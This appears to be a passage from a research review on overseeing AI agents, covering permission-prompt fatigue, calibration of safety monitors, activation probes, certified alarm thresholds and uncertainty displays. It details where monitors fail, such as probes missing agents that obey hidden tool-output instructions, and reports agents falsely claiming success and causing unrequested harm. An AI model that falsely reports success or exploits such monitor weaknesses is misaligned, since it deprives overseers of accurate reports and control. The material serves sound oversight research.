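Claude Code's permission prompts are like alarms that rarely signal a real problem. Under manual approval, the agent asks before running any command the user hasn't already allowed, so most prompts concern harmless commands. Users approve 97% of the prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through without reading. The approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, since careful users would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were objectionable. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but that doesn't show whether they read the prompts either, because they may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

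Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence because the right answer was known. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command. The experimenters changed only the text of the prompt, so the command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Claude Code's automatic monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

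The monitor blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the monitor allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from the monitor's 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the monitor caught, but only about 5% of those it missed. The 5% figure is imprecise because it rests on only six commands, but there is no sign that the testers were better at catching the commands the monitor missed.

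Over a session, the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% to about 5%, as it would with alarm fatigue, while the monitor's rate did not change. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline. Even early in a session, testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

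The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and developers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers were. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for this experiment, and a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The false-positive rate of 0.4% that Anthropic measured earlier suggests that the monitor doesn't block everything, but that rate comes from a different set of commands.

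Usage data suggest that many developers avoid the prompts when they can. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of these users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely. These developers avoid false alarms but also miss any true ones, as hospital staff do when they silence a monitor.

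Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. The sessions came from people's own projects, but users had chosen which mode to work in, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier tasks. Together with the experiment, this comparison still makes a good case against asking a person to approve every command, but it applies less to operators who see only a few alarms a day, each with a reason attached.

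### Alarms that state how likely they are to be right

An interface can make alarms more informative by grading them. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as "caution" for a possible problem and "warning" for a probable one. Suppose the monitor in the worked example divided its 509 alarms into 50 warnings, of which 7 were correct, and 459 cautions, of which 2 were correct. Then 14% of warnings would be correct, compared with about 0.4% of cautions. Operators who reviewed only the warnings would spend 50 and prevent harms worth 700, for a net gain of 650 instead of 391. They would miss two more harms a day but do 459 fewer reviews.

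This gain depends on the share of cautions that are correct being below the 1% threshold for review. If 1.2% were correct, operators should still review every alarm, and the grades would only help them decide which to review first. Grades are also of little use if the monitor can't separate stronger evidence from weaker.

Experiments with likelihood alarms have had mixed results. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues gave participants a tracking task and a second task, monitoring a numerical display. An alarm for the second task had either two levels or four. Schuler reports that the four-level alarm improved performance only when the tracking task was difficult. The study had just six participants, though each completed about 8,000 trials.

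Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones, with and without the option of checking the underlying data. Du and colleagues report that people in this and similar studies generally trusted and followed alerts more when the alerts were more certain. The likelihood alarms mainly helped participants with their other task, because the alarms helped them decide when to look away from it. An operator with several duties could likewise do the other duties better without catching any more harms.

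Other experiments found little or no improvement in detection. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) marked possible submarines on a simulated sonar display with rings that showed how likely each was to be real. The rings influenced where participants looked and how readily they reported a target, but did not make participants better at telling targets from noise. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an automated aid gave a yes-or-no judgement with an estimate of its certainty. The aid was fairly accurate, but people used its advice inefficiently and gave it too little weight. They gained much less from it than pairs of people gained from working together.

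### Which figure to show

An interface can tell operators how accurate the monitor is overall instead of grading each alarm. Du and colleagues tested which accuracy figure helps most. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while looking for people in photographs from simulated drones. They could see only one of the two tasks at a time. An automatic detector announced "Danger" when it identified a person, and participants could follow it or switch screens to check. Each participant completed 50 trials with a less accurate detector and 50 with a more accurate one. A person was present in 30% of trials, but the researchers did not tell participants this base rate.

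Each group saw a different description of the same detectors. The table gives the figures each group saw and its reliance, measured as how often its members did not check when a detector gave no alarm.

| Figure shown | Less accurate detector | Reliance | More accurate detector | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms and share of silences that were correct | 54% and 92% | 84% | 78% and 97% | 91% |
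| Share of all judgements that were correct | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Share of threats flagged and share of safe scenes left unflagged | 87% and 69% | 38% | 93% and 89% | 60% |

The group that saw what share of threats were flagged and what share of safe scenes were not had the lowest total scores, by roughly 0.7 to 1 point out of 15. Those participants switched screens more often than necessary and did worse at the joystick task. The figures they saw correspond to sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which developers usually publish for a monitor. An operator has to combine these figures with the base rate to work out how likely a threat is after an alarm or a silence, and these participants had to guess the base rate.

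The choice of figure had no significant effect on compliance or on how many threats participants detected. Participants in all three groups checked alarms often, and some explained that they found the joystick task boring. The experiment therefore supports showing operators how far they can trust the system when it gives no alarm, but provides little evidence that a predictive value improves their response to alarms.

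Du and colleagues treat 92% and 97% as the ideal reliance rates because those were the shares of silences that were correct. This is the same mistake as matching. Participants couldn't tell which silences were wrong, so a reliance rate close to 97% doesn't by itself show that they made good decisions. The higher total scores are better evidence of that.

The experiment also lacked a control group that saw no accuracy figure. Schuler later added one and found that participants given accuracy information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those without it. Participants in Du and colleagues' experiment learned after every trial whether their answer had been correct, so they could also judge the detector from experience. Operators overseeing AI agents rarely get such feedback on cases that raise no alarm, so they may depend more on the figure they see.

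The wording of the figure can also matter. Schuler cites a 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive test had a disease. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. For the worked example, an interface could state that about 9 of the last 509 alarms were correct.

But that statement alone could encourage operators to ignore nearly all the alarms, as most of Bliss and colleagues' participants probably would have. The interface could also display a note that a review is worthwhile whenever more than 1 alarm in 100 is correct. None of these experiments tested whether operators who are told this would keep opening alarms that are almost always false.

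## How a monitor's confidence is estimated

A statement such as "9 of the last 509 alarms were correct" describes all of a monitor's alarms together, so it doesn't help an operator choose between them. To help with that choice, the interface has to attach a confidence figure to each judgement. This figure can come from several sources, which fail in different ways.

### Calibration and its error measure

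The standard definition of calibration appears in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026). Let c be the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 if the judgement is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that the system states. Among all judgements made with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be right. Calibration is a property of many judgements together, so a single case can't confirm or refute it.

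Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort judgements into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of judgements that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the judgements. The table shows this calculation for 100 invented judgements.

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × weight |
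|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points | 9.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 55% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 5 points | 0.5 |

The error is 9.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 11 points, or 0.11. It depends partly on the choice of bins. If we merge the lower two, the new bin holds 40 judgements with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 67.5%. The total error falls to 10 points, because overconfidence in one of the original bins partly cancels underconfidence in the other. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best in a comparison.

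### Calibration without discrimination

The monitor in the table was right 75% of the time overall. If it had assigned 75% confidence to every judgement, its calibration error would have been zero, but an operator would have had no reason to check one judgement before another. Likewise, a monitor in the worked example that assigned every action the base rate of 0.1% as its probability of harm would be perfectly calibrated but would not help an operator tell which actions were more likely to be harmful.

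Such a monitor lacks discrimination, the ability to give harmful cases higher scores than harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would ruin the calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

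The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The monitor in the table scores 0.198, which is worse than the 0.188 it would get by always stating 75%. If the interface replaced its figures of 95%, 75% and 55% with the observed 80%, 70% and 60%, the score would improve to 0.183. That is still only slightly better than always stating 75%, because the monitor's confidence barely separates right judgements from wrong ones.

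### When harm is rarer than in testing

Confidence that was calibrated in testing can be badly wrong in use. Suppose the developers of the worked example's monitor test it on 1,000 actions, half of them harmful. It flags 450 of the 500 harmful actions and 25 of the 500 harmless ones, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. An interface that showed "95%" beside each alarm would be calibrated on this test set. In use, only 1.8% of the alarms are correct, because 0.1% of actions are harmful instead of 50%.

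If only the base rate of harm has changed since the test, a simple correction works. In the test, the odds that an alarm was correct were 450 to 25, or 18 to 1. The odds of harm before any alarm were 1 to 1 in the test and are 1 to 999 in use, so the odds after an alarm become 18 to 999, a probability of 1.8%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites two established methods of this kind. One adjusts a classifier's outputs to a new base rate, and the other also detects the change. If harmful actions in use also look different from those in the test, the monitor's sensitivity changes too, and adjusting for the base rate won't be enough.

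The correction also requires an estimate of the base rate in use. In principle, we can calculate this from the share of actions the monitor flags, by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate. In the worked example this gives (5.085% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 0.1%. But if the true false-positive rate were 4.9%, the same share of flags would imply a base rate of 0.22%, so when harms are rare, a tiny error in the false-positive rate can more than double the estimate.

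*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into a test of content moderators, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items so that a model couldn't score well by flagging everything. The top-ranked model, Gemma-2-9B, flagged 92.5% of the harmful items and 27.2% of the harmless ones, so about 77% of its alarms were correct. If only 0.1% of the items were harmful and the model flagged each kind at the same rate, about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct.

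### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. If a monitor has to answer "flag" or "do not flag", rescaling the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1 gives a confidence figure with almost no extra computation.

A monitor's confidence is often too high. Hu found calibration errors between 0.127 and 0.368 for the five models in the main ranking, all fairly small open models. The model with the lowest error missed 54% of the harmful items, so a low calibration error is a poor reason to choose a monitor. Conversely, two of the strongest classifiers in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence than a model built on a different principle.

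Temperature scaling can correct much of the overconfidence. It divides the log-odds of every verdict by one number, the temperature, which developers choose to fit a set of labelled cases. At a temperature of 3, a confidence of 99% becomes 82%. In Hu's test, this cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It didn't change any verdicts or the order of the cases, so it couldn't improve discrimination. Hu fitted the temperatures on data in which half the cases were harmful, so the rescaled confidences would need the base-rate correction before anyone displayed them for rare harms.

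An interface could instead use the token probabilities of the agent it watches. These measure how predictable the agent's wording was to its own model, which has a weaker connection to whether the work is correct. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the scores of a separate verifier on mathematics problems. At a false-positive rate of about 30%, the verifier caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the token probabilities caught about 50%. For agents that operate apps and websites, *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 measures derived from token probabilities and told failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73.

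### Confidence stated in words

Many companies use models through a service that hides token probabilities. They can still prompt the model for a confidence estimate, given as a number or a phrase.

When a model is asked how confident it is, its answers may hardly vary. In Li and colleagues' study, an agent running on the model Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps. An operator could pick out the least certain tenth of the steps for review, but could not rank the steps that all scored 1.0. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

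Agents are also overconfident partway through a task, when an operator could still intervene. Halfway through the long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), average stated confidence was 77%, but 31% of the runs eventually succeeded. The calibration error was 0.46 at that point and 0.34 at the end. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

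In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration was noticeably better in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer service but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An operator could therefore rely more on the newer agents' average confidence, but not necessarily on the ranking of individual tasks by confidence.

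Research on how models produce these statements helps explain the mixed record. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that a model forms an internal estimate of its confidence while it answers, before being asked for one, and that this estimate contains information beyond the token probabilities. But *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) shows that stated confidence predicts whether the model will commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. An agent's statement that it is "95% confident" may therefore mean little more than that it is about to go ahead. Hu found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities for every model tested, which is compatible with Kumaran's result because stated confidence can be closer to actual accuracy on average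 and still be worse at identifying errors.

Confidence in single steps is also a poor guide to whether a whole task will succeed, even if it is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time and each have a stated confidence of 50%. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the task, but the task succeeds 50% of the time if the steps always succeed or fail together, and never if one succeeds only when the other fails.

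### Classifiers on internal activations

A developer with access to a model's internals can train a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The probe produces a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Probes take little compute to run and often have a high AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, but they can still perform poorly at the chosen threshold.

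Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used probes to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. This is possible because a harmful case can outscore 92% of harmless ones and still fall below a threshold set above 95% of them. Gao had planned on at least 40 cases where the agent obeyed and considers the test too small for firm conclusions. In two other tests, monitors that combined activations with the visible text had higher AUROCs and caught 64% and 72% of harmful cases at the same 5% target.

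A threshold can also be wrong even when the order of the scores is intact. In *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), one probe separated two classes perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but did no better than chance at its inherited threshold. Resetting only the threshold raised its accuracy to 97%. Shire and Kim set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. In the worst case, the share flagged rose to 15%, but AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison at this setting, so developers who tracked only AUROC would have missed the change.

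### Agreement across samples and models

Another approach is to run the same monitor on a case several times, with some randomness in its reasoning, and treat the share of runs that agree as its confidence. Answers should count as agreeing when they mean the same thing, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Lin and colleagues point out that this is harder to judge for agents, because whether two different commands are equivalent depends on their effects in the task.

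Running a monitor repeatedly reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that when a safety monitor redid its written reasoning, its verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Repeated runs of a monitor like this will agree almost completely on most of its mistakes too.

Using different models should help, but their errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models that acted as judges. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

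n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which here is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth only 2.0 to 2.4, and the best single judge outperformed the panel. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If a company builds its panel from the strongest models, an interface that shows "9 of 9 monitors agree" will therefore overstate the evidence considerably.

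### Uncertainty in the case and in the model

Disagreement among models can still help explain why a judgement is uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself. If a user tells an agent to "clear out the old reports" and the agent deletes last month's, the record may not show whether the user wanted those deleted. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the agent runs a command that never appeared in the monitor's training data. More data or computation could reduce this second kind of uncertainty.

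Suppose two monitors each put the probability of harm at 50%. They agree that the case is unclear, so the uncertainty appears to be aleatoric. If one says 5% and the other 95%, the average is again 50%, but at least one of them must be missing something. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, separates the two situations:

total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + disagreement between them.

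The total entropy is 1 bit in both situations. In the first, all of it comes from the individual models. In the second, each model's entropy is only 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the models, which is the epistemic part.

This is difficult to apply to a language model. A company that runs a single model gets no disagreement, so the formula counts all uncertainty as aleatoric, including uncertainty that comes from the model's ignorance. Models that share a gap in their knowledge will also agree with each other. The distinction is useful where it can be made, because ambiguity is a reason to ask the user, while ignorance is a reason to look something up or pass the case to someone better informed. The distinction is less clear for agents, because an agent can sometimes reduce noise by querying an unreliable tool again.

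### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction avoids the need for calibrated confidence. In its original form, it produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Schirmer and colleagues use a related method to set alarm thresholds. They take any score, calibrated or not, and apply it to held-out cases that played no part in training. If n of these cases are harmless and a threshold would flag k of them, the threshold is acceptable for a target false-positive rate ε when

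(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 99 harmless cases and a target of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next case also being a false alarm. The developer picks the acceptable threshold that flags the most cases.

This keeps the false-positive rate within the target on average over all the held-out sets the developer might have drawn, but the rate may exceed the target for a particular set. A stronger guarantee limits the chance of that to, say, 5%, but needs more data. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. The true false-positive rate can exceed 5% only if all m cases came from the lower 95% of scores, which has probability 0.95^m. That probability falls below 5% at m = 59, the minimum that Gao gives, while the average guarantee needs only 19 cases. One of Gao's tests had 23 independent harmless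 cases, too few to certify even a 10% target, so the procedure set no threshold.

Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. The average version requires exchangeability, meaning the new case could swap places with any held-out case without changing the probabilities. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, thresholds intended for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which certifies alarms for robots, notes that its guarantees on unseen tasks are supported only by experiments, not by mathematical proof.

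The guarantee also applies only to the unit that the developer calibrated. If a monitor checks each step with a false-positive rate of 5% and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks. The guarantee still holds if only the base rate changes, because it covers only harmless cases. For the same reason, it doesn't establish how many harms the monitor catches or whether a given alarm is correct.

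### Certified alarms for computer-use agents

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an alarm for agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen. The agent attempted 361 tasks and did not fully complete 71, which counted as failures whether or not they caused harm. In 64 of the failures, the agent ended by claiming success, so its own report was a poor signal.

At every step, the monitor combines six measurements into a score S. They include the number of tokens the agent wrote, how often its reasoning contained phrases such as "not working", and how far the next screen differed from what successful runs would suggest. It then updates a running total W:

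new W = max(0, old W + S − 0.5).

Ordinary steps push the total back towards zero, while persistent trouble makes it grow until it crosses the threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs. They fitted the measurements on some of these runs and tested thresholds on the rest, starting with the strictest. They stopped at the first threshold for which the data could not rule out a false-positive rate above the target, and kept the one before it. This gives 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is no higher than the target.

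With a target false-positive rate of 10%, the alarm caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and its actual false-positive rate was 6.6%. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the procedure on 200 random splits of the data, the false-positive rate on unseen runs exceeded the target in 4.5% of them, close to the intended 5%. The alarm caught 41% of failures on unseen runs, compared with 34% for an alarm that only counted steps or tokens, so much of the benefit comes from detecting that a run has gone on too long.

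About 20% of the tasks failed, so these rates imply about 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones, a predictive value of about 61%. If only 1% of tasks failed, the same rates would make about 6% of the alarms correct, and the certificate would still be valid. An operator could easily mistake "certified at 10%" for a 90% chance that an alarm is right.

The alarm missed failures that were quick and looked normal. It caught 61% of the failures in tasks that used several applications, 22% in the browser, and none in the media player or in document editing. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan without trouble, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the required style.

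The certificate also failed to hold when the agent changed. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one, the false-positive rate tripled at the old threshold. An interface that displays a certified rate should therefore state which agent version and kind of task it was certified for, and remove the rate when either changes.

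## How uncertainty is drawn and what readers take from it

A designer can show a monitor's confidence figure as a number, a word, a grid of dots or a blurred mark, and the choice affects what operators notice and whether they act. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on bus times, weather forecasts and sports predictions, so applying it to oversight interfaces involves some extrapolation.

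### Showing a range of possible values

Suppose a bus will most likely arrive in 12 minutes but could take anywhere from 7 to 20. The traditional way to draw this kind of uncertainty is an error bar, a line that covers a stated share of the possible outcomes, often 95%, with a mark at the best estimate. Many readers treat the ends of the line as hard limits. Padilla, Kay and Hullman, in *Uncertainty Visualization*, give the example of US hurricane maps, which surround the forecast path with a cone. The cone's edge marks only a 66% interval, but people believe that places just outside it are fairly safe, even after instructions on how to read it.

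Other readers miss the uncertainty altogether. The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc found that people mistook the ends of an error bar around a forecast temperature for the day's high and low, even though a key beside the chart explained the bar. The length of a bar can also mislead. A bar showing how precisely researchers know an average is shorter than one showing how widely individual outcomes vary. According to Padilla and colleagues, people who saw the shorter kind overestimated a treatment's effect and offered to pay more for it.

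A density plot replaces the line with a curve that is highest over the most likely arrival times. The chance that the bus takes at least eight minutes is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the right of eight, and readers find that share hard to judge by eye. A gradient plot is a strip that is darkest at the most likely times and fades towards both ends. It has no edge to misread, but readers can't easily turn a shade of grey into a probability.

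To draw a quantile dotplot, a designer divides the possible outcomes into, say, 20 equally likely groups, places one dot in the middle of each group and stacks dots that fall close together. The dots form a hump like the density curve, but each stands for a 5% chance. If two dots are left of eight minutes, the bus has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of taking at least that long. Readers can quickly count a few dots near the edge, but they lose that advantage if they judge the overall shape instead.

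A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one outcome drawn at random, such as a bus arriving after 11 minutes and then one arriving after 15. Readers can estimate a probability by counting how often an outcome appears. No frame shows the best estimate, so readers can't look only at it and ignore the other outcomes, though some average the frames in their heads. Padilla and colleagues warn that viewers of an animated storm forecast may think they are watching the storm develop.

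Designers can instead blur a mark that is already on the screen, or make it more transparent, as uncertainty grows. People find both effects intuitive, but Mason, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation*, consider it virtually impossible to read a number from transparency. They also examine a colour scheme that blends map colours together where the data are uncertain. In their example, the same data show a clear pattern on one map and almost none on another, because the two maps scale the uncertainty differently. A faded mark may therefore reflect the designer's choice of scale more than the quality of the evidence.

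### Showing the chance of a single event

Whether an agent's action is harmful is a yes-or-no question, so the interface needs to show only one probability. An icon array shows it as a grid of identical symbols, often 100, with the share that is filled equal to the probability. Readers compare the filled part with the whole grid, which helps counter denominator neglect, the habit of comparing counts without their totals. Padilla and colleagues cite a study in which people judged a cancer that kills 1,286 of 10,000 patients riskier than one that kills 24 of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. The grid has to include the empty symbols, because readers tend to ignore a total that appears only in the text.

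A percentage takes less space, but readers may treat a small one as no risk. Verbal labels such as "low" are simpler still, but people interpret the same phrase differently, and its meaning can change with the context, according to research cited in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018).

### Displays that led to better decisions

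Fernandes and colleagues tested whether uncertainty displays help people decide when to leave for a bus. The 408 online participants each made up to 40 decisions with one of ten displays on a mock phone screen. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. Leaving later gave them more time at home but a higher chance of missing the bus. The researchers scored each choice by dividing its average payoff by that of the best possible choice, so luck didn't affect the score.

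With a 50-dot quantile dotplot, participants reached about 97% of the best payoff by the end, 5 percentage points more than with a predicted bus arrival time alone (95% interval 2 to 8 points). Their decisions were also more consistent. Participants did nearly as well with a cumulative plot, a curve that shows the chance at each minute that the bus has yet to arrive.

Text had mixed results. Some participants read a sentence giving a time and the chance that the bus would arrive then or later. When the chance was 85%, they learned little and did about as badly as people who saw no uncertainty. Those who saw the 60% or 99% version did nearly as well as people who saw a 20-dot plot. Fernandes and colleagues think a single probability can't be adapted to different costs and benefits, whereas readers can take whichever probability they need from a dotplot.

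Weather forecasts also led to better decisions when they included uncertainty. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes an experiment in which 304 students managed a town's road maintenance. Each simulated night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads, or pay nothing and face a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting is worth its cost when the chance of freezing exceeds 1,000/6,000, or about 17%, which is the same rule that applies to reviewing alarms.

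All participants saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw a percentage ("20% chance"), a count ("20 out of 100 days like this") or a recommendation. The temperature-only group lost an average of $330 per decision compared with the best possible choices, while the percentage group lost $223 and the count group lost $205. The recommendation group lost $293, which was not significantly better than the temperature alone.

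These figures come from participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who started with the less accurate ones, the format made no significant difference, so seeing poor forecasts early may cancel the benefit of a good display. Participants did about equally well with the percentage and the count. Counts helped the physicians in Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's study, but those physicians had to combine several figures to find the chance of disease, whereas LeClerc's participants received the finished probability.

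### When a percentage discourages action

LeClerc's participants had more trouble just above the threshold. When the chance of freezing was 17% to 23%, they should have salted the roads, but the percentage group failed to do so 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the temperature-only group. Just below the threshold, the percentage group salted needlessly 10% of the time, compared with 30% for the temperature-only group. Seeing the percentage made people less willing to salt on both sides of the threshold. Those in the percentage group who reported a cut-off put it at about 31% on average, and only 2 of 226 participants mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

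In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc showed some of them how to calculate the 17% threshold and gave them a recommendation each night. These students made fewer errors near the threshold than the temperature-only group, but their expected costs were not significantly lower. They still failed to salt on 48% of the nights in the 17% to 23% range. They did not see the nightly probabilities, so the experiment did not test displaying a probability next to its threshold.

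The percentage had a much larger effect when the event was rare. In another experiment, LeClerc analysed the decisions of 286 students who also had to guard against a drop to 0°F (−18°C). The special treatment cost $2,000 and the penalty was $12,000, so the threshold was again 17%. On one critical night, the chance of such cold was 10%, 17%, 24% or 31%, depending on the student's group. Some students saw this percentage beside the forecast temperature. Others saw an odds ratio, which compared the odds that night with those on a typical winter night. The table shows the share who bought the special treatment.

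| Chance of 0°F or below | Temperature only | With percentage | With odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (treatment not worthwhile) | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% (worthwhile) | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% (worthwhile) | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% (worthwhile) | 83% | 29% | 91% |

When the chance was 31%, most students who saw only a forecast of 2°F took the precaution, while most of those who also saw the percentage did not. Nearly everyone who saw an odds ratio of 13.5 acted. But the odds ratio also led 41% to pay for treatment they didn't need, and on ordinary nights students who saw it made worse decisions than those who saw the percentage. Each figure in the table comes from only about 24 people who each made one decision, though the overall differences between formats were significant.

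### Accurate estimates and poor decisions

The percentage group had the exact probability and still often chose badly, because a decision also requires the right threshold. People can also go wrong by using the wrong feature of a chart. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) showed 622 online participants how many points a fantasy sports team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the team would score more with the player than without, then decided whether to pay $1 million to add the player for a better chance at a $3.17 million award. The team had a 50% chance of the award without the player, so the purchase paid off only if the player raised that chance above about 82%.

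Each participant saw one type of display (intervals, densities, 20-dot quantile dotplots or animated outcomes), with a line at the average in half the trials. Without the line, estimates were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with densities, 14.0 with animations and 14.8 with intervals. Yet participants seemed to make the best decisions overall with densities and no line. When the distributions were wide, participants in every group bought too readily. Without the line, they bought half the time when the chance of winning was 9.5 points below break-even. Adding the line increased this bias by about 2 points.

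The participants' accounts help explain these errors. Of the 442 who described their method clearly, 62% compared how far apart the two distributions were and did not mention their width, while only 8% said they took width into account. A given gap means less when both distributions are wide, because they overlap more. Of 121 people who watched the animations, 19 counted how often the two scores changed order, which was the best way to make the estimate.

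The two tasks also required different information. Participants had to compare the two distributions to make the estimate, while the purchase decision depended on how much of the new distribution lay above the score needed for the award. Many people who made poor estimates still made good decisions. Kale and colleagues paid participants for good decisions but not for accurate estimates, which may explain part of the difference.

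### Why reviewers name no best format

Padilla and colleagues conclude that no format suits every purpose. Mason and colleagues found earlier reviews similarly inconclusive, including one with a full page of conflicting evidence on whether to represent uncertainty with colour hue.

Researchers measure the success of uncertainty displays in different ways. A blurred mark will score badly on a test of how accurately people read a value, even if the blur rightly stops them from relying on a poor estimate. Trust is also a doubtful measure, because accurately showing that evidence is weak should reduce it. Some experiments also change several features at once. Mason and colleagues describe one that compared bars with error bars against animated samples, so the difference in results could have come from the movement, the shapes or the information shown.

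Researchers also disagree about what uncertainty displays are for. Some, including Fernandes and colleagues, treat uncertainty as information people should be able to read. Mason and colleagues regard it as noise, and argue that a good chart makes well-supported patterns easy to see and hides those that could be due to chance. Such a design would suit a chart of a monitor's weekly false-positive rate, since it would discourage operators from reacting to random fluctuations.

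Fading alarms in proportion to their uncertainty would be a bad principle for a list of rare alarms. In the worked example, each alarm is 98% likely to be false but still worth reviewing, so fading them would hide the cases that operators should open.

### Four displays for the same alarm

Operators overseeing AI agents may have less time than the participants in these experiments, and they deal with much smaller probabilities. Fernandes and colleagues' participants took about 10 minutes to make 40 decisions, or at most 15 seconds each. At 15 seconds each, an operator would need more than two hours to review the worked example's 509 daily alarms.

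The table applies four formats to the worked example. The middle case assumes that the monitor's false-positive rate has doubled to 10%.

| Display | Alarm (1.8% chance of harm) | Alarm after the change (0.9%) | No alarm (0.01%) |
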